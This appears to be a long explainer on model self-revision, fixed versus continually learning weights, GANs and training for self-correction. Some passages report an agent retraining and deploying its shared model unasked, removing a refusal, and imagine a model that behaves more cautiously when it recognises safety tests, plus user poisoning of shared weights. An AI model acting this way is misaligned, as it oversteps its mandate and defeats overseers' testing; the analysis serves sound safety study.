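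Attempts that repeat themselves are less likely to succeed later. Among length attempts that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, those that had only repeated themselves had about one twentieth the odds of later success of those that had never done so, after adjusting for how far the draft was from the target and other differences. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, since a model's inability to make the required edit could cause both. Allowing more revisions helped little. The researchers continued 144 failed attempts for up to 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded, 10 of them Llama's.

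Removing the earlier dialogue helped stuck models start revising again, but most attempts still failed. Jiang and colleagues took 203 attempts at a length task in which Llama or GLM had started repeating itself at the third revision or later. They continued each attempt from the same draft and report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. Without it, Llama was 42 percentage points more likely to write a new draft next, and GLM was 49 points more likely. The next edit also reduced the error more often, by 18 points for Llama and 24 for GLM. But final successes rose only from 9 to 18 of Llama's 83 attempts and from 4 to 10 of GLM's 120.

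Three other models gave mixed results on lexical and compositional tasks. Removing the dialogue made the model more likely to write a new draft in some combinations of model and task and less likely in others, and it barely changed final success in most combinations. Starting a fresh chat with only the latest draft may therefore stop the model from repeating that draft, but the model will still struggle with the kinds of edits it does badly.

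### Answers that persist despite good criticism

Feedback on word count is unusual because it includes the size of the correction needed. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions where they have to rethink their answers, including competition maths, graduate-level science and trivia. One model answered the question. A second model, which could see the correct answer and often a full solution, wrote a critique, and the first model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The answering models, which included Claude 3.7 and several Llama models, improved but consistently levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

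Detailed criticism did help. On 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, Llama-4 Maverick reached 73.3% with critiques from a stronger model, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with the critiques and about 86% without them. The GPQA scores are less impressive than they look, because each question has four options and a program that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt. Most of Maverick's remaining errors on GPQA must have come from repeating options that the feedback had already ruled out.

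The researchers tried to prevent this by sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the target.

Some of the criticism was faulty, even though its writer could see the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to use the feedback, and up to 31% to poor critiques. The word-counting experiment avoids the problem of faulty criticism, so it is the cleaner test of repair.

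*Feedback Friction* also links persistence to confidence. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how much they varied, using the entropy

H = −Σ P(answer) · ln P(answer),

which is zero when all the samples agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. When entropy was near zero, feedback removed almost none of the errors. At higher entropy it removed 40% to 80% of them. However, the model had already read a critique when it produced these samples, so low entropy may partly record its failure to change its answer instead of explaining it.

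The models' statements did not predict what they would do. When asked whether they understood the feedback, they said yes more than 95% of the time, and they said just as readily that they would update their view. They then often failed to correct the answer.

### How earlier replies mislead later ones

A model's earlier replies can also make its later answers worse when a user is only adding information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model might answer that he needs three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which reduces the net gain to 12 an hour and makes the correct answer five hours. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from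 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. The models tended to answer too early and then rely on those answers after the user supplied the missing facts.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in 150 real conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to the users' messages, with the original assistant's earlier replies in its context. A judge model flagged 14% of the new replies as carrying over something harmful from an earlier one. Most often, the new reply kept the earlier approach despite the user's correction or new instruction. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting that belonged only to the old method, which introduced a bug.

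When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 problems of the three most common kinds disappeared, so length alone did not cause them. Their complete disappearance is not very surprising, because a model cannot carry over an error from a reply that has been removed.

Deleting the whole history made replies much worse, because earlier context can supply constraints missing from the latest message (*Beyond the Final Prompt*, 2026). Replacing the old replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better.

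Training can also reduce the problem. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to respond more as it would have without its earlier replies, and its accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%. The training also used the complete instruction to guide the final answers, so reducing the influence of earlier replies may account for only part of the gain.

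### Open-ended work

A word count does not show whether a revision is good. A model can cut a text to 100 words by deleting the most important sentence, as long as it keeps the required phrases. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether revisions kept names and other specific terms. Adding that requirement lowered success on length tasks from 88% to 85% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 43% to 31% for Qwen3.7 Plus. They did not measure whether the text kept its meaning or read well. Criticism of an essay or a business plan is rarely complete, and competent critics may disagree about what needs to change.

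In *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), most large models had much more trouble finding the faults in their answers than fixing them. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays, humanities essays and maths. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged which ones an answer met. Without feedback, even strong models barely improved over five turns; Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points. When told which criteria they had failed, most large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose by almost 80 points to 98.4%.

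Repair is usually harder than the checklist results suggest, though, because the feedback gave the model the criteria for its final score, a few at a time. An essay can meet every criterion on a checklist without being persuasive. Skill at one kind of repair also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Llama 3.1 8B outdid much larger models at reaching an exact word count but gained only 28.7 points from the checklist feedback.

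## Why released models do not change their weights during a conversation

A correction made during a conversation lasts only as long as that conversation. A developer could in principle make it permanent by running a training step on each correction as it comes in. Developers don't do this partly because they lack a reliable way to tell good corrections from bad ones or to add knowledge without damaging existing knowledge. They also want to limit costs and control what a released model learns.

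### A wrong lesson outlasts the conversation

In the earlier example, a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100, and revision corrects three errors. If revision also makes 5% of the right answers wrong, training the model on these changes would teach it three corrections and, on average, 4.5 new errors. A bad revision in a conversation affects one answer for one user, but training on it makes the same error more likely for everyone who asks.

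Users' reactions look like a better signal because they come from outside the model. Kongsilp tested them in a simulated online shop (*Learning through Discernment*, 2026). A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights worked on 30 shopping requests a day, and each night a program trained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge used the shop's true score, the model's result on a fixed exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Most of the gain came from learning to complete a purchase instead of browsing until the attempt ran out of steps. Nightly updates can work, at least for a simple skill and with a correct signal.

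In another version, a second model judged each attempt only by what the simulated user did and said next. On the first night, three of the five runs each trained on one to three failed attempts that had ended with the user warmly thanking the model for trying and then leaving. These runs scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. When the model judged its own attempts, the runs improved for several days and then declined.

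Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it rarely mistook politeness for approval. But it could not correct for users who were mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or order, and in 80% of the lessons the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it.

Most conversations lack a reliable signal to train on, which is a technical limit. Conversations that include program tests are an exception, because a developer can train the model on whether the program passes or fails.

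### What separate weights would cost

A model with 70 billion weights, stored as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, takes up 140 GB. Holding them in memory requires at least two Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 GB each. The chips have to read all the weights from memory to produce one token. At 3.35 terabytes a second per chip, this takes two chips about 21 milliseconds.

Providers process many conversations together in a batch. One pass through the weights can produce the next token for 64 users almost as fast as for one, because all 64 use the same weights. If each user had a personal version of the model, the chips would need to hold and read 64 sets of weights at 140 GB each, or about 9 terabytes.

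Training needs even more memory. With Adam, a common optimiser, each weight typically takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each step. For 70 billion weights, that is 1,120 GB, the full memory of 14 H100 GPUs, not counting the intermediate results needed to calculate the gradients. A training step on a conversation also takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it.

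An adapter is much cheaper. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed, and training adds a small correction to some or all of the model's large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. If W measures 8,192 by 8,192 and r is 16, that means about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million.

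In a model with the layout of Llama 3.1 70B, corrections of this rank to every large matrix in its layers add up to about 207 million numbers, or 0.41 GB per user. Training them takes about 3.3 GB of memory on top of the 140 GB for the fixed weights. Storing these corrections for a million users would take 0.41 petabytes, compared with 140 petabytes for full copies of the model. Users in a batch can still share the multiplication by W, with each user's correction added separately.

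The obstacle to giving each user separate weights is therefore cost, and adapters cut the storage needed by a factor of more than 300. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, according to Transformer, which says the method suits small updates better than large changes in skill. Newer designs could raise the cost again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on models that learn during use, points out that changing a large part of the weights for each user would again prevent requests from different users from being processed together in batches.

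### Little data and catastrophic forgetting

Even with adapters that take little compute to train, one conversation provides very little training data. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that favours written notes over weight updates, makes the same point about a month of recorded work. Usable lessons are even scarcer. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a rule with error-free access to the user's verdict accepted at most seven lessons from 420 shopping tasks.

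To get a lasting effect from so little text, the program has to repeat it many times or change the weights in large steps. Either can damage what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by training a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

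Some runs repeated each fact in two fixed formats. Others used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked new questions about the first 19. The model answered 1% of them correctly after the repeated statements and 46% after the varied examples. With a second set of facts, it answered 2.9% and 36.8% correctly. The original model, given the fact in its context instead, answered 91% correctly, though under more lenient grading.

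How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on one fact and then on ten more. The model correctly answered about 8% of questions on the original fact when they trained the later facts by repetition, and about 46% when they used varied examples. How they had trained the original fact made no clear difference. Training a model on one user's correction with varied examples would therefore not protect that correction from later training by repetition.

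Repeating a sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples did, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The facts were also probably harder to learn than ordinary news because they contradicted what the model had already learned.

The model had partly retained the forgotten facts. Training had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, and a median of 69% of that rise remained for facts on which the model now failed every question. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) similarly describes cases in which brief training on a few old examples restores lost performance. Such retraining would help a developer who notices the problem, but not a user who needs an answer in the meantime.

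Forgetting is a technical limit that developers can reduce but not remove. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in old training data greatly reduces it, although a small model near its capacity may have to overwrite some old information to store new information. The original data is often enormous, so replaying a good selection of it is more practical in a planned training run than after every message.

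### Hostile users and private text

A developer could avoid keeping separate weights for each user by training one shared model on everyone's conversations as they happen, but then any user could change the answers that others receive. In the toy model from the first section, one training step raised the probability of "return" from 0.5 to 0.62. If ten users in a row pushed for the same token, the probability would reach 0.91. A real model has far more weights and would take more messages to shift, but a coordinated group can send thousands.

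Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual warning against letting a model learn from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, saying it would get smarter through conversation, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay is weaker evidence about training than its reputation suggests, partly because some of the offensive posts came from a "repeat after me" function that echoed what users typed. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but it never published enough about the design to establish whether the conversations changed any weights or whether Tay stored users' phrases and reused them. The episode still gives companies reason to expect that some users will abuse a bot that is advertised as learning from them.

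A model trained on private text can reveal it even without an attacker. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a system in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. When asked to fix the application's wrong answers, the agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, although nobody had told it to train anything. The experiments also showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that ran on the model.

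If shared weights are trained on text from a conversation, the provider can't restrict access to that text as it could with a document, and anyone who can query the model might extract it. Giving each user a separate adapter would avoid much of this problem, since the provider could delete the adapter along with the user's account. Developers could accept the risks of poisoning and leaks, or reduce them with filters and separate adapters, but those who keep the shared weights fixed choose not to take those risks in live conversations.

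### Safety tests describe a fixed model

Before release, developers and government institutes test whether a model will help with dangerous tasks such as writing malicious software. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) argues that the test results stay valid only because users get the same model that the testers examined. If the model learns while people use it, the results gradually become invalid.

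An imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, illustrates the argument. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and passes its tests. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss attack techniques with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at them. Other users, most of them honest, object when it refuses a request, and training for user satisfaction makes it refuse less often. CodeBot might also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. All of this could happen without an attacker. More frequent testing would not fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from all its interactions would also learn from the tests.

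*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also raises the concern that learning could change the concepts safety training depends on. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests might stop refusing some of them if later training changed what it classifies as harmful.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four remedies, none of which is fully developed:

- **Drift bounds** would require the running model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested one, and trigger new tests if it moved too far.
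- **Update logging** would record what the model learned in use, so that investigators could trace a change in its behaviour.
- **Compartmentalisation** would keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the network and confine learning to another part.
- **Continuous certification** would replace one-off approval with monitoring, and give regulators a live view of the model's behaviour.

A limit on how far a model can drift before it is retested may miss dangerous changes, depending on how drift is measured. Suppose a developer uses the average KL divergence between the answers of the original and updated versions. If one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, and the divergence is 5 on that prompt and zero on the others, the average is 0.00005. The model could stop refusing the dangerous request without triggering a new test.

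Compartmentalisation faces a more basic problem. In current models, as acknowledged in the Oxford argument itself, no barrier separates the weights that carry safety training from the rest. An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, but its corrections can still change any answer, including a refusal. The initiative also hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms behind a refusal have survived an update, but current methods for studying a network's internals mostly rely on the network staying fixed.

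Logs and live monitoring look more achievable, but they mostly help people discover a harmful change after it has happened.

Notes from a memory feature can change how a model responds even when its weights are fixed, and testers cannot read those notes in advance. But a developer can delete a bad note and still have the model that passed the tests. Developers would have reason to choose fixed weights for the sake of testing even if they solved forgetting and found a reliable signal.

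### What developers do instead

Developers use conversations to change their models between versions. They collect conversations and feedback, train a new version, test it and release it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists evaluation and improvement after deployment among the stages of development. The delay gives developers time to remove private details, hostile examples and examples that would teach the model bad behavior, and to mix in older data. If the new version is worse, they can keep the previous checkpoint in service.

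Much of this material comes from consumers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the setting that allows this is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and opting out applies to new conversations. By default, the company does not train on data from its business and education plans or from developers whose software uses its models through the API.

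Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asks users of the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company may train on their chats. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but cannot undo its effect on a model already trained on it. These terms do not cover Anthropic's commercial services or API.

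Other providers also collect conversations to improve their products. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) names Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI alongside ChatGPT and Claude. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. A user's correction may therefore influence a later model, but the user cannot tell whether it did.

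### The case against fixed weights

The delay between versions has drawbacks. If CodeBot's training ended in January, its weights contain nothing about a software library released in March. CodeBot may also repeat a mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it many times.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this inability to learn on the job was a major bottleneck to general intelligence, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed. According to the publication Transformer, some people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Chief executive Dario Amodei said there was evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

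*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the technical obstacles may soon be overcome, mainly because of Google's Titans and Hope, small prototypes that change some of their weights as they read. It also argues that such changes would be useful, because a context has limited room and a model that learns from it probably recombines ideas it already has, whereas training could form new ones. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's work probably only made models forget a little less.

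*Prosaic Continual Learning* questions whether models need to change their weights during use, and proposes a long context, good notes and frequent new versions instead. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. These numbers are invented but cautious, since most notes could point to longer documents stored elsewhere. If new versions came out every day or every hour, the essay adds, the result would be much the same as a model that learns continuously. At that pace, safety testing would probably become the bottleneck.

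The two essays differ mainly on whether a model can write down what it learns on a job. The 91% and 46% that O'Neill and colleagues measured suggest that context works much better than weight changes for plain facts, even allowing for the difference in grading. Notes also helped the simulated bank's customer-service agent a great deal. There is much less evidence about skills that are hard to put into words, where changing the weights might matter most.

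Models whose weights change during use may first become common inside individual companies. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* imagines firms paying for a model that trains continually on their own code, documents and messages. Each firm would pay for its own weights, and software tests would provide a reliable training signal for some of what the model learns. Private text would stay within the firm, though departments may have secrets from one another. The firm would still have to deal with the model forgetting what it learned earlier, and someone would have to retest the model after each change.

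## How generative adversarial networks improve, and why a self-critique is different

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train each other. The generator makes samples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to make better fakes. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

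A GAN improves because training changes the weights of both its networks. A language model that writes an answer, criticises it and writes another seems to do something similar, but a conversation changes no weights, so the similarity is not a reason to expect the model to keep improving.

### How the two networks train each other

The generator turns random numbers into a sample. The discriminator takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training alternates between two updates:

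- The program shows the discriminator a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones. It knows which are which, and it changes the discriminator's weights to raise D(x) on the real samples and lower it on the generated ones.
- The program then makes new samples and changes the generator's weights to raise D(x) on them. The discriminator's weights stay fixed during this step.

Both updates act on the same number,

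V(D, G) = E_real[ln D(x)] + E_gen[ln(1 − D(x))],

where E_real is the average over real samples and E_gen the average over generated ones. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it, so the objective is min over G, max over D, of V(D, G). In practice the generator usually maximises ln D(x) instead, because V gives it almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects everything it makes.

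For a fixed generator, each possible sample x contributes p_data(x) · ln D(x) + p_gen(x) · ln(1 − D(x)) to V, where p_data and p_gen are its probabilities in the real data and under the generator. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best discriminator:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

Suppose the only possible pictures are a cat and a dog. Cats make up 20% of the real pictures, but the generator produces them 60% of the time. The best discriminator scores the cat 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 and the dog 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, which pushes the generator to make fewer cats and more dogs. If the next update brings the generator to 50% cats, the retrained discriminator scores them 0.29 and 0.62, so the push is weaker but in the same direction. When the generator reaches 20% cats, both scores are 0.5 and even the best discriminator can only guess. Over this process,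 V, measured with the best discriminator, falls from −1.21 to its minimum of −ln 4, or about −1.39.

### How the training can go wrong

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN's generator converges to the distribution of the real data if the discriminator is optimal before every generator update and the updates adjust the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, GANs adjust a network's weights instead, which the proof does not cover. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes failure to converge as the largest problem facing GANs.

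The two pictures show one way this training can fail. If the program keeps updating the generator without retraining the discriminator, the dog's score stays at 0.67 and the cat's at 0.25, so the generator learns to make only dogs. A retrained discriminator would then give dogs 0.44 and cats 1, and the generator could switch to making only cats, after which dogs would score higher again. Researchers call it mode collapse when a generator makes only a few of the kinds of sample in the real data. The tutorial reproduces an experiment in which a generator produced one cluster of points at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

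Updating both sides at every step does not guarantee convergence either. In a game where one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it, the equilibrium is x = y = 0. With step size η, gradient updates turn (x, y) into (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With a step size of 0.1, the players are 64% further from the equilibrium after a hundred steps than when they started, even though each moved in the direction that improved their own score. With infinitely small steps, they would circle the equilibrium forever.

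### What a self-critique lacks

The model acted as both author and critic when it criticised its own summing loop and replaced it with the formula, but the exchange lacked four features of GAN training.

A GAN update changes the networks' weights, which makes the generator more likely to produce better samples from any random input and the discriminator better at judging them. When a language model critiques its own answer within a conversation, its weights stay the same.

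The critic had no real data to compare the answer with. A GAN's generator learns about the real pictures only through the discriminator, which sees them. A model criticising itself has only the conversation and what its weights already contain. If its standard for a good answer were simply what it tends to write, p_gen would replace p_data in the formula, and every answer would score 0.5. Models can do somewhat better than that because they can check some answers more reliably than they can produce them, as the satisfiability problems showed. But when the same false belief affects both the answer and the critique, there is no outside example to expose it.

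The discriminator's loss rises whenever it mistakes a fake for a real sample or a real sample for a fake, and the next update makes that mistake less likely. GPT-3.5 was neither rewarded for a correct critique of its own work nor penalized for a wrong one. After it found a non-existent error in its correct calculation about the yogurts, it would be just as likely to make the same mistake the next time.

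Finally, no gradient ran from the critic to the author. A GAN's training program can work backwards through the discriminator to find how each pixel should change to raise D(x), and then through the generator to find how each weight should change. A critique reaches the author only as text. Text can be more informative in some ways, because it can identify the error and suggest a repair. *RADAR* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, gives its generator written feedback from the detector instead of numerical rewards. But the author may ignore or misapply a written critique, as many models did even with exact word counts.

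### Two copies that argue

Two copies of a model told to argue still lack what makes a generative adversarial network improve. They have the same fixed weights, and neither has real examples that the other lacks. The instruction to win only adds text to the context, and winning with a false claim incurs no loss that would change a copy's later behaviour. The copies also exchange only text, so neither receives a gradient from the other.

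The debate may still improve the answer, but a simple vote often does as well. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests, then read one another's answers and revise their own. The final answer came from a vote. Voting without debate raised a Qwen model's average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%, while the best of nine debate set-ups reached 73.8%. For a Llama model, voting raised it from 62.0% to 72.4%, and the best debate set-up reached 69.9%.

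Nearly all of Qwen's shortfall came from an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods scored almost the same on average. The results are therefore better evidence that debate adds little to voting than that it usually lowers scores.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of debate in which each copy has points for each answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's points. Suppose all five copies start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each copy then adds a point for every answer given, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right and two are wrong, which brings the copy to 6 points against 4, still 60%. In a particular debate, all five answers might be right, raising its chance to 80%, or all five wrong,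 lowering it to 30%, but the expected value stays at 60%, which makes the process a martingale.

The model leaves out the quality of the arguments, since a good one and a bad one each add a point. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate raises expected accuracy if copies give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory in which one response that strongly fits the correct idea makes the next round more accurate. Both conditions seem plausible for some tasks, particularly where a copy can recognise a good argument it did not think of. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models so that their private critiques of a debate favour the truth, but this changes the weights.

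### Why images were easier than text

A GAN's gradient has to pass through the generated sample to reach the generator. This works for images because a small change in a pixel's brightness, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, slightly changes the discriminator's score. Text can't be changed in such small steps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that slightly changing a token would probably not produce another token in the vocabulary.

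In the earlier toy model, a small increase in the weight w might raise the probability of "return" from 0.5 to 0.51. The sampled token usually stays the same, and if it changes, it jumps straight from "for" to "return". The sample therefore has no slope that the training program can follow.

Yu and colleagues got around this with reinforcement learning, treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as the reward. The method needs no gradient through the token, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose the generator is equally likely to produce "return" or "for", and the discriminator scores them 0.7 and 0.6. The true gradient of the expected reward with respect to w is 0.025, a slight push towards "return". An estimate from one sample is +0.35 if the generator drew "return" and −0.30 if it drew "for", so half the samples push the wrong way. It would take an average of about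 170 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

Subtracting the average reward of 0.65 from each score removes the noise in this small example. It helps much less with a 20-word sentence, where a single score reflects all 20 choices and doesn't show how much each one contributed. *SeqGAN* estimated the value of a half-finished sentence by completing it several times and averaging the discriminator's scores. Other methods replace the sampled token with a smooth approximation, which makes the gradients less noisy but biased.

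### Text GANs against ordinary training

Language models usually learn by likelihood training, which adjusts the weights to make each next token in real text more probable. Training on text the model didn't write gives it little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. GANs seemed to offer a solution because their generators learn from their own samples. *SeqGAN*, by Yu and colleagues, reported large improvements over likelihood training on poems, speeches and music, but its generator had first gone through likelihood training.

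Later comparisons were much less favourable to text GANs. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, found that earlier papers had reported only their best run, although text GANs' results varied greatly with the random starting weights. They tried up to 100 settings for each method, then retrained it seven times with the best one. An ordinary language model did at least as well as every GAN they tested, and adversarial training consistently made results worse. Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, estimated the probabilities text GANs assign to real text and found them substantially worse than those of the best language models.

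Some of the GANs' apparent advantage came from a loss of variety. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, examined a popular test in which a network with known probabilities produces artificial training data and then scores the generator's samples by how improbable they are, so lower scores are better. The test does not penalise repetition. *SeqGAN* scored 8.74 and the best GAN 6.91, compared with 9.40 for ordinary likelihood training. But lowering the likelihood model's temperature to 0.4, which makes it choose probable tokens more often, reduced its score to 5.50. At a temperature near zero it scored 4.58, the best of all, although it wrote the same sequence every time.

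Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the models over a range of temperatures, measuring both quality and variety. On real news text, likelihood training produced higher-quality output than the GANs at every level of variety, even though the researchers had tried six times as many settings for their own GAN. The variety of that GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. One *SeqGAN* sample in their paper begins "You only certainly might not rush it down for those circumstances".

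Two later attempts narrowed the gap. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) avoided likelihood training entirely by having the discriminator score every token and by averaging over large batches to reduce noise. The resulting model was comparable to a likelihood model on measures of quality and variety, but its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for the likelihood model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The measure favours models trained directly on likelihood, but the difference is large.

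*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the trouble to discriminators that only recognise the kind of fake they trained on. A discriminator trained on samples at the normal temperature gave human summaries an average probability of 0.79 of being human, and gave machine summaries written at temperature zero 0.76, so it could barely tell them apart. The researchers trained the generator mostly on its more probable outputs and trained the discriminator on the same kind of text. They also mixed in some older samples to discourage cycling.

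In writing questions about a passage, an ordinary GAN lowered a small model's score for overlap with human questions from 19.65 to 18.84, while the best of the new versions raised it to 20.85. With a larger model, three human judges rated the new version's questions as more fluent than those from likelihood training alone (4.36 against 3.80 out of 5) but slightly less answerable (4.01 against 4.11). Scialom and colleagues report that the new versions were the first text GANs to beat likelihood training, but the gains were modest and the generators had started out with likelihood training.

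### Why a language model does not need a discriminator to imitate text

Many image generators cannot easily compute the probability of a given picture, so a discriminator gives them a way to learn without it. A language model can compute the probability of any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argue that this makes a discriminator a roundabout way of raising the likelihood of real text, which training can do directly. (NLP is natural language processing.)

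Their proof shows how any successful discriminator can be used to improve the model's likelihood. The model's loss is the average of −ln p_gen(x) over the real samples. Suppose a discriminator flags generated samples more often than real ones, by a margin a. Multiplying the probability of every flagged sample by e^(−a), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, lowers the loss by at least a²/2.

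In the cat and dog example, a discriminator that flags every cat flags 60% of the generated pictures and 20% of the real ones, so a = 0.4. The correction lowers the generator's share of cats from 60% to 50% and its loss from 0.835 to 0.695, a drop of 0.14, which is more than the guaranteed 0.08. Repeating the correction would bring the share towards 20%. Likelihood training could reach 20% in one step, by counting the cats in the real data. For long texts, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a version that works one token at a time, because there are too many possible texts to rescale all their probabilities at once.

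The two goals can differ when the model is too simple to fit the data. If a model describes people's ages as evenly spread from 0 to some maximum, likelihood is highest when the maximum is the age of the oldest person alive, which was 119 when the paper appeared. Any lower maximum would give that person a probability of zero. But with a maximum of 119, about 17% of the ages the model generates would be 100 or older, which a discriminator would easily detect, so a lower maximum would look more realistic. The equivalence holds when the models and the discriminators are similar in power, so this exception probably matters less for large language models, which can fit very complicated distributions.

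The argument also applies only to imitating the training text. Developers who want something else, such as correct answers or good writing, need a further training signal. Some recent methods, including those in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) and *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), use a discriminator to help provide it.

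## Training a model to revise its own answers

Developers can train a model to revise its answers well, so that the skill lasts beyond one conversation. Many models seem able to correct themselves but rarely do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models would correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. On average, they missed 64.5% of such mistakes. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced that figure by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which would bring it to about 7%. Models probably miss these mistakes because their training data has few examples of self-correction, and models that have seen few examples rarely write a word like "wait" after their own errors.

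### Learning from revised answers

An early method used self-critique to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an Anthropic model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They produced each training example in four steps:

- A user asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
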